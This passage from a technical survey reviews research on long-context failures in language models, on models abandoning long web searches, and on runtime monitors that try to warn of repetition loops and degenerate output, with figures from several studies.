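Wu and colleagues measured both failures in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 sets of tasks. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversal, while retrieval tasks with several similar items were relatively more prone to insensitivity. The task rankings for the two models were moderately correlated (rank correlation 0.66), but they differed sharply for tasks that asked for the neighbour of a given item. These tasks ranked among the three most prone to reversal in Qwen but between 34th and 38th in Llama.

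The researchers then weakened, froze or strengthened the fast pairs in selected heads, depending on the task. This improved accuracy on about 65% of the task sets, by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen and 25 in Llama, without retraining. Changing the rotation can therefore affect long-context performance directly. But each gain is the best of several settings, chosen on the same examples used to measure it, so gains on new examples would probably be smaller.

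### Whether more attention restores performance

If thin attention causes the errors, adding attention in the right place should reduce them. Dangal and Shakya tested one version of this idea in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026). In the small models they studied, average attention fell by about 80% to 90% between tokens 5 places back and tokens 80 places back. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay information across this distance, so they added a constant to those tokens' attention scores before the softmax.

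Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but predictions didn't improve overall. GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model showed no significant gain. OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model, improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. A larger Llama model got worse, though that result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. They also argue that a slower decline in attention doesn't predict better retrieval. But when three models had to pick a name from four similar facts at a distance of 80 tokens, the results suggested that it does.

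| Model | Fall in attention by 80 tokens | Correct name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 59% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |

The model whose attention fell least was the best at the task. This doesn't rule out a link between attention and success, but three models that also differ in size and training can't establish one. The results within OPT-1.3B are better evidence against a link, because its success rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while its attention fell. But the facts were also further apart at longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

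This experiment can't settle what happens in long contexts. It covers distances of only up to 100 tokens, and the researchers confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of 5 and directed it to function words rather than to the needed fact. A more relevant test would be to increase attention to the original code in Liu's task, in a long text without rival codes, and check whether the errors disappear.

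### What leading models still lose

Leading models from 2026 rarely fail to find a single stated fact in a long input. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models scored close to the maximum on recall, but did much worse at state tracking, which means following a long series of changes, and at pattern learning, which means making a prediction from many examples.

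Some state-tracking tasks are simple in principle, such as saying where balls are under cups after a long series of swaps. Researchers tested leading models on three such tasks and told them not to use code. The models often did no better than simple guessing strategies. Longer inputs also contain more swaps, and a single mistake can ruin the answer, so a drop in accuracy on longer inputs isn't necessarily caused by length itself.

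Pattern learning is a fairer test because more examples should make the task easier. For instance, models had to predict a chess player's next move from earlier games or estimate how someone plays rock-paper-scissors. Some models improved at first as the input grew, but performance then generally fell. On both kinds of task combined, some models lost up to 80% of their performance between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Since additional evidence made predictions worse, dilution or position encoding could be involved, but Yen and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals.

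Poor strategies also caused some failures. One Qwen model wrote out the cup swaps one by one and ran out of output tokens before finishing. In two market examples, the answer matched the last number in the data, so GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, treated this as a rule and ignored the rest of the data. Letting models use more reasoning tokens helped up to about 16,000, after which the gains levelled off.

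*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) varied input length and the number of reasoning steps separately. It gave models the reference lists of real scientific papers, mixed with unrelated text, and asked whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. When the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, a difference that could be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 40%. Longer chains had a clearer effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 75% with chains of 8 papers to 54% with chains of 32.

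On yes-or-no questions about chains of 16 or more papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models almost always answered no. To test whether the models were ending the search early, Tran and Saparov used multiple-choice questions in which one paper was reachable, then added the option that none was. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14% and it wrote about half as much, while Gemini 3.8 Flash still got 97% right. The questions and input text were otherwise the same, so Luna could often find the answer but stopped looking once it could answer that no paper was reachable.

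### Giving up in long searches

Models also stop early when they search the web. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four large open models that could take in about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens at once. The models tried to answer difficult questions by searching and reading pages, and every result stayed in the context. As the context grew, more runs ended with the model either reporting that it couldn't find the answer or giving a wrong answer while noting that some of the clues didn't fit.

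One question was who governed a country's least densely populated state in 2005, given that the state had a long border with a neighbouring state. The model treated the country as the United States and chose Alaska. It noted that Alaska borders no other state, but still named Alaska's governor. The correct answer was Shilendra Kumar Singh, who governed an Indian state.

On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 45% to 58% of runs ended in one of these two ways, depending on the model, and none ran out of space in the context window. Long runs tend to involve harder questions, which could explain part of the pattern, but the same endings were common in failed attempts at questions the model usually got right.

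Unsuccessful searches seem to make models more likely to give up. Models gave up more often in runs with a larger share of unproductive steps, even among runs of similar length, and in longer runs, even among those with a similar share of unproductive steps. Telling the models to continue had almost no effect, lowering the rate of giving up from 58.2% to 57.8% in GLM-4.7. Researchers could test whether the content of the failed searches or their length is responsible by replacing them with neutral text of the same length and letting the model continue.

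Shortening the history worked much better. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on BrowseComp, with a limit of 100 turns.

| Treatment of the search history | Correct | Gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer | No answer before the limit | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 22 |
| Keep the latest results, and summarise if still too long | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 47 |
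| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 58 |
| Give subtasks to separate agents that return summaries | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57 |

All three methods raised accuracy, but they also required at least twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain comes from searching for longer. Xia and colleagues then had the model summarise its history at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000. This cut the share of runs in which the model gave up or ended with an uncertain wrong answer from 20.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%. In most of the other runs, the model kept searching until it reached the limit.

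## Whether cheap signals can warn of a breakdown

Some changes inside a looping model, such as the drop in entropy, are easy to measure while the model is still writing. A monitor turns these measurements into a score for each token and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks for a monitor. The first is classifying a finished response, which is enough for discarding bad answers. The second is detecting a failure under way, which lets a program stop the response and avoid generating the remaining tokens. The third is warning of a failure before it starts, which is the only one that leaves time to change course before the text degenerates.

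Researchers usually rate monitors by AUROC, which ignores when the alarm comes. They typically represent each response by its highest token score, so a monitor that peaks deep inside a loop can rate as well as one that peaks before the loop starts. Medical alarms have the same problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 for those made before doctors began to respond. The model may have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

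### What a monitor can measure

| Signal | What the monitor needs | Added cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The tokens written so far | Very low | Share of recent tokens that are distinct |
| Confidence | Next-token probabilities | Very low | A long run of tokens above 90% |
| Hidden states | Access to the model's internals | Low | A probe at one layer |
| Attention | Attention weights from many layers | Higher | Share of attention on the prompt |

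A user of a closed chatbot can apply text rules to its output, and confidence rules if the provider returns probabilities. Only whoever runs the model has access to its hidden states and attention weights. A probe adds little computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Attention weights are harder to obtain because much of the software that speeds up attention never stores them in full.

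### Rules for text and confidence

One simple rule based on the output text counts how often the latest sequence of $n$ tokens has appeared. After $c$ appearances, the score is $1 - 1/c$, which is 0 the first time, 0.5 the second and 0.95 the twentieth. Another rule measures the share of sequences in a recent window that repeat earlier ones. Neither rule can detect a new loop until the loop has completed its first cycle.

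Confidence rules average the entropy, or the log-probability of the chosen tokens, over a recent window. They can raise false alarms because normal text also contains predictable stretches, such as the brackets and field names in a data file.

The April 2026 paper *LoopGuard* combines both kinds of signal. Its monitor makes three checks.

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Distinct tokens as a share of the last 256 | Below 0.2 |
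| Compressed size of the recent text as a share of its original size | Below 0.12 |
| Consecutive steps at which the top token has a probability above 0.9 | 6 |

The monitor raises an alarm only if at least two checks are positive and the recent text either has contained almost nothing new for four steps or ends in a short repeating pattern. It cannot raise an alarm during the first 64 tokens or for 32 tokens after each alarm. After an alarm, the program deletes the repeated text from the model's memory and keeps the opening and a sparse sample of the rest.

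These thresholds work best for detecting short loops that have already repeated many times. Suppose a 25-token loop follows ordinary text. The first check is positive only if the 256-token window contains at most 51 distinct tokens, so the loop has to fill roughly 220 positions, or about nine cycles. The compression check requires a similar amount of repetition, and at least one of these two checks must be positive for an alarm. A 120-token loop with 70 distinct tokens would probably never set off the alarm, because the window would hold only about two copies.

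Combining the signals worked better than using confidence alone. On prompts that made every response loop without the monitor, 35.4% of responses still looped with the confidence-only version, compared with 1.3% with the full version. The confidence-only version also intervened more often, 7.6 times per response instead of 4.8, and 21.2% of its interventions came too early, compared with 1.7%. The test can't measure how often the monitor intervenes in responses that wouldn't have looped, because it included none.

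### A classifier at the end of each paragraph

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, use hidden states to interrupt reasoning models that repeat themselves. They split each chain of reasoning at its blank lines and label a paragraph as repetitive if it means almost the same as an earlier one. They then find the point where a run of repetitive paragraphs begins and train a linear classifier to tell paragraphs before that point from those after it. The classifier uses only the last layer's hidden state at the blank line after each paragraph.

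The program stops the model after two consecutive flagged paragraphs of at least 10 tokens, or five shorter ones. It cuts the flagged text, adds a sentence about focusing on the core problem, and lets the model continue with a limited budget. The classifier adds at most about 0.4% to the running time.

On four test sets, the classifier for a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 90% to 94% and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 under greedy decoding. At temperature 0.6, its accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell to 78% and its AUROC to 0.80. The training labels may partly explain the drop. They count every paragraph after the cutting point as part of a loop, but at temperature 0.6 the model had often moved on. Only 14% of the AIME paragraphs after that point were repetitive, compared with 82% under greedy decoding.

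The effect on accuracy suggests how many alarms were premature. On school mathematics problems at temperature 0.6, the model answered 89.8% correctly without interruption and 78.2% when the program ended its response at the alarm. At least one response in nine must therefore have been cut off when it would have reached a correct answer. Letting the model continue after the alarm restored accuracy to 89.7%, so a false alarm does little harm to accuracy if the intervention is mild.

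How much the method shortens responses also depends on the temperature. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it shortened them by 54% under greedy decoding, but accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At temperature 0.6, it shortened them by 14% with no loss of accuracy.

This classifier is designed to detect loops, not predict them. In one response, the model kept returning to a mistaken sum. The classifier's score was almost zero at paragraph 209 and still below 0.0001 at paragraph 255, when the model restated the same confusion. The score had reached 1 by paragraph 430.

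### Adding up the evidence sentence by sentence

Duan and colleagues try to raise the alarm before exact repetition starts. Their linear classifier can distinguish sentences inside a loop from normal reasoning with more than 99% accuracy. To use it for prediction, they average the last layer's hidden states over each sentence $i$, compute the classifier's score $x_i$, and keep a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

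Here $r$ is the average score in healthy responses. The total grows while scores stay above that average and falls towards zero when they drop below it. The alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

For example, suppose $r$ is −2 and five sentences score −2.5, −1, −2, 0.5 and 1. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 3.5 and 6.5. If the alarm requires a total above 3 for two sentences in a row, which a single odd sentence would usually not produce, it goes off at the fifth sentence.

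In eight reasoning models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before exact repetition began, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised an alarm on 24% to 34% of healthy responses. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to raise an alarm, the method caught 72% to 86% of the loops, but the false alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

These numbers come from greedy decoding on LoopBench, a set of tasks designed to cause loops, and from test sets in which about half the responses looped. Some test sets may have had only 50 healthy responses, in which case an observed false-alarm rate of 28% is compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 42%. The long lead also depends on how the onset is defined, because an alarm that comes when the model is repeating ideas but not yet exact wording is early for the verbatim loop but may be late for the semantic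 one.

### Scoring alarms against the onset

De Negri and colleagues designed a test, PREWARN, to separate warning from detection. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. They counted a response as degenerate if it entered a repetitive pattern that lasted until the limit. They placed the onset at the first token of the first cycle, before a reader could see any repetition.

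Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the responses that reached the limit and quoted the text where each loop began. Human reviewers then read every such response in the test data. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the model's "degenerate" labels. In 74% to 92% of those cases they also kept the starting point it had quoted, and in the rest they moved it.

Each monitor got a threshold in advance. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of healthy responses in a separate validation set, the threshold for a false-alarm budget $\beta$ is

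$$\tau^* = \min\{\tau : \text{alarms raised on } \mathcal{H} \le \beta\,|\mathcal{H}|\}$$

With a budget of 5%, the monitor is as sensitive as possible while raising an alarm on at most one in twenty healthy validation responses. De Negri and colleagues then froze the threshold and ran the monitor on new responses.

Their main monitor was a linear probe at one layer of the unmodified model, trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. They compared it with random alarms and with six training-free rules based on length, repetition or confidence. For looping responses that triggered an alarm, the percentages below show how often the first alarm came before the onset.

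| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| Length-only rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Best untrained rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Probe on the unmodified model | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Probe's median first alarm | 172 tokens before onset | 137 before | 108 after |

The length-only rule fires when a response reaches the token limit. Every degenerate response reaches it and few healthy ones do, so the rule has an AUROC of about 0.999, even though it always fires too late to give a warning. Random alarms are a useful comparison because some will precede the onset by luck. None of the untrained rules did much better than random alarms.

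The probes caught 99% to 100% of the loops in all three models, but Mistral differed from the others in timing. In Apertus and Llama, the probe flagged tokens at about three times the earlier rate in the last 256 tokens before the loop began. In Mistral, the rate didn't rise until the loop had begun. The sign of a coming loop may be weak or absent in Mistral, or a linear probe may be unable to detect it.

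AUROC was almost useless for choosing a probe. In Apertus, it stayed above 0.96 at every layer, although the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the final 256 tokens as the probe at the worst. De Negri and colleagues also altered the scores of finished probes in two ways, keeping the highest score in each response. AUROC was the same in both cases, but about 95% of first alarms came before the onset when they shuffled the scores within each response, compared with at most 2% when they erased every score except the highest.

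They also trained small added weights in the layers below the probe. This more than doubled the share of tokens flagged among the 256 before the onset, but the share of first alarms that came before the onset rose by only 4 to 6 percentage points. Many of the extra flags came more than a thousand tokens before the loop. This version also takes more compute, because part of the model has to run a second time.

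Results for the simple probe depend heavily on the permitted false-alarm rate and on the prompts.

| First alarms before the onset | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% budget | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% budget | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| 10% budget | 75% | 72% | 38% |
| 5% budget, new prompt sources | 46% | 20% | 12% |

The new sources were competitive programming and medical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of training and calibration. On these sources, the median alarm came after the onset in all three models, and Mistral's result was below the 20% for random alarms. However, the probes raised false alarms on only about 0.3% of healthy responses there, so the thresholds were much stricter than the budget required, and the results resemble those for the 1% budget. Recalibrating on a sample of the new prompts might recover some of the lost warnings.

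Averages over the new sources can also hide large differences. With the added weights, Llama's probe fired before the onset in 95% of loops from the programming source and 2% of those from the medical source.

### How many alarms are right

A monitor's false-alarm rate can look low while most of its alarms are false, because healthy responses greatly outnumber looping ones. If $\pi$ is the share of responses that loop, $d$ the share of loops caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

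$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the PREWARN test, 3.2% of Apertus responses looped, or 32 in 1,000. A monitor that caught all 32 with a 5% false-alarm rate would also flag about 48 of the 968 responses that didn't loop, so 40% of its roughly 80 alarms would be correct. If the probe's 66% rate of early detection held, about 21 of the 32 correct alarms would come before the loop started. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 3.3%.

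| Per 1,000 responses | Looping responses | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loops caught, 5% false alarms | 32 | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| The same with Llama's loop rate | 78 | 78 | 46 | 63% |
| The same with Apertus's rate on new sources | 2 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 76% caught early, 28% false alarms | 32 | 24 | 271 | 8% |

The last row uses Duan and colleagues' rates for a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Those rates come from a different test, with reasoning models, greedy decoding and tasks chosen to cause loops, so the row is only an illustration. It counts only early alarms as correct, but even if the monitor eventually caught all 32 loops, only about 11% of its alarms would be right.

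Whether 40% is good enough depends on what the system does after an alarm. Deleting every flagged response would remove more healthy answers than loops. Asking the model to wrap up, or starting a new attempt, would do much less harm.

Early warning hardly matters for saving tokens. On Apertus, the median loop ran for 3,276 tokens between its onset and the limit. The rule that counts repeated sequences caught 99% of these loops, typically 187 tokens after onset, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Stopping generation at that point would avoid more than 90% of the wasted text without access to the model's internals. The same rule caught only 81% of loops on Llama and 91% on Mistral, but the rule based on the share of repeated sequences in a window caught at least 99% on both.

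The better reason to want an early warning is that it might make it possible to rescue the answer. De Negri and colleagues haven't yet tested whether acting on their alarms prevents loops. Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that it might, since replacing two tokens at the start of each loop greatly reduced looping. But they knew where the loops began, whereas a monitor's alarm can come hundreds of tokens too soon. A test could make the same replacement at each alarm and, for comparison, at random points in other responses.

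### Signals from attention

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, warn of a breakdown with a classifier that sorts each response into one of four states: answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting excessively, or looping. Its inputs are the length of the response, how attention divides between the prompt and the text the model has written, and whether a word that occurs in both receives a similar share of attention in each. Its accuracy averaged 89.8% across five models.

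The classifier's probability for the last two states rose well before repetition began. On questions with a missing premise, it reached 50% at token 450 on average and 90% at about token 1,600, while repetition began around token 4,447. But on some prompts designed to cause loops, it reached 90% only after repetition had started.

These averages cover only responses that went wrong, so they don't show how often each threshold would trigger a false alarm on healthy reasoning. A few very early alarms can also make the average early even when many alarms came late. It is hard to tell how much the attention measurements add, because length is one of the classifier's three inputs and length alone gave a near-perfect AUROC in the PREWARN test.

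Zhang and colleagues also shifted the model's attention back towards its normal pattern after an alarm. Across the five models, this lowered the average loop rate from 37.0% to 27.2% and raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 67.5% to 71.5%. The loop rate fell by 16 points in two distilled DeepSeek models but by only 2.4 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Unlike an alarm alone, this intervention provides causal evidence that the abnormal attention helps sustain some loops. But most of the loops in this experiment were deliberately provoked, and spontaneous ones may respond differently.

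### Repetition that belongs in the answer

Many good answers are repetitive. A model may fill in a table, check the numbers 41, 42 and 43 in the same words, or write a line 100 times because the user asked for it. De Negri and colleagues told their labelling model to treat repetition as legitimate if deleting every occurrence but the first would lose information needed for the task. Even so, the human reviewers overturned 17 verdicts of degeneracy, mostly on enumerations and searches that were still useful.

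A rule that only counts repeated tokens can't apply this test. A probe might, because hidden states also carry information about the task, but De Negri and colleagues did not check whether their probe does. An overall false-alarm rate would not show this. If 5% of healthy responses were long enumerations, a monitor could flag all of them and no other healthy ones, and still meet a 5% limit on false alarms. Developers who need tables or code would have to measure false alarms on those tasks separately.

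Xie and colleagues describe a borderline case in which their program stopped a model at paragraph 318. The model had been trying values one after another, from $k=1$ into the twenties, without reaching a conclusion. They count this as a success because the search wasn't converging, but stopping the model would have been a mistake on a problem where the next value was the answer.

Duan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving numerical loops out of their early-warning test. De Negri and colleagues treat a response that loops for a while and then ends on its own as healthy, so some of the alarms they count as false may have been reasonable.

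### Broken text that does not repeat

Text rules also miss failures that don't repeat the same wording. *LoopGuard* acknowledges that its signals may not respond to text that repeats the same meaning in different words. Such rules could miss the larger Gemma 4 models' endless self-correction if each correction used new words.

Confidence rules can miss a different kind of failure, in which a model loses the task but still writes fluently. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times for each token; the term doesn't refer to repetitive output. The researchers added random noise to the internal state of eight looped models at the last position of the prompt, then let them answer.

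In five of the models, the prompt enters the block only once, at the beginning. When the noise was four times as large as the state, these models produced either broken text or fluent text about something else, such as mathematics or Python code. Some began to reason confidently about problems that weren't in the prompt. The other three models receive the prompt again on every pass through the block, and noise fifty times as large as the state barely affected them.

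A repetition counter would miss a fluent answer to the wrong question, and such text might also have ordinary entropy. Olszowiec and colleagues describe the tone of these answers, which doesn't establish what probability the model assigned to each token. The noise was also artificial. Still, the result shows that a monitor for this kind of failure has to compare the answer with the prompt, which measures of repetition and confidence don't do.

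### What an alarm reveals about the cause

A signal can accurately warn of a breakdown without identifying its cause. Entropy, for example, is low in a loop regardless of what started it. A trained probe can also rely on features that only accompany loops. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually began later than the point where healthy responses ended. The probes also flagged more tokens in healthy responses the longer those responses ran, so they may partly be detecting length.

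The probes with added weights may be classifying the whole response rather than detecting an approaching loop. On Apertus's new prompt sources, one of them flagged 92% of the tokens that came more than 256 tokens before a loop began, while raising false alarms on only 0.2% of healthy responses. But nearly all of those loops came from programming prompts, so the probe may have been picking out a type of attempt that tends to fail.

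How a signal changes can sometimes help narrow down the cause of a breakdown. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tests this for models that deteriorate during training. It tracks the effective rank of a small Qwen model's hidden states, a measure of how many independent directions they vary in. Duplicated training data and too high a learning rate had opposite effects on this measure, so a monitor that checked only for the usual change missed the duplicated data completely.

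However, this signal was slower to warn of a breakdown than measuring how well the model predicted new text. It also eventually raised false alarms on the healthy control runs, because they differed from one another by more than the thresholds allowed. The experiment used only three random seeds and studied damage to the weights, so it doesn't show that the signal would work on a finished model's outputs.

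### Alarms for the other failures

De Negri and colleagues survey earlier monitors for loops, harmful content, deception, invented facts and failures of AI agents. They list none for glitch tokens, repetition of a single word, models that read their own output, or long contexts. The closest result they cite is by Oladri, Jawahar and Mohamed (2026), who used hidden states to predict whether a reasoning model would run out of tokens. Their predictor reached an AUROC of 0.61 on one model, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

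Developers can screen the vocabulary for glitch tokens in advance, so a runtime alarm is less necessary for them than for other failures. For the repeated-word failure, Yona and colleagues' mechanism suggests checking for hidden states that suddenly become very large far from the start of the text. This check would take very little computation, but researchers would first have to establish that the large states reliably appear before the model stops repeating the word, and that they are rare in normal text.

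A conversation between copies of a model may drift for hundreds of rounds with no clear point where the breakdown begins, so PREWARN would not apply directly. A monitor could compare the meaning of recent messages with earlier ones, but a long discussion of one subject would also score as highly similar. Testing this monitor would require people to mark where a conversation stopped being useful, and they might disagree.

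In Liu's experiment with long contexts, attention on the relevant passage fell along with accuracy, so a drop in attention might warn of a breakdown. But Liu knew in advance which sentence contained the answer. In ordinary use, a monitor would first have to find that sentence, and the model may be failing at that same task.
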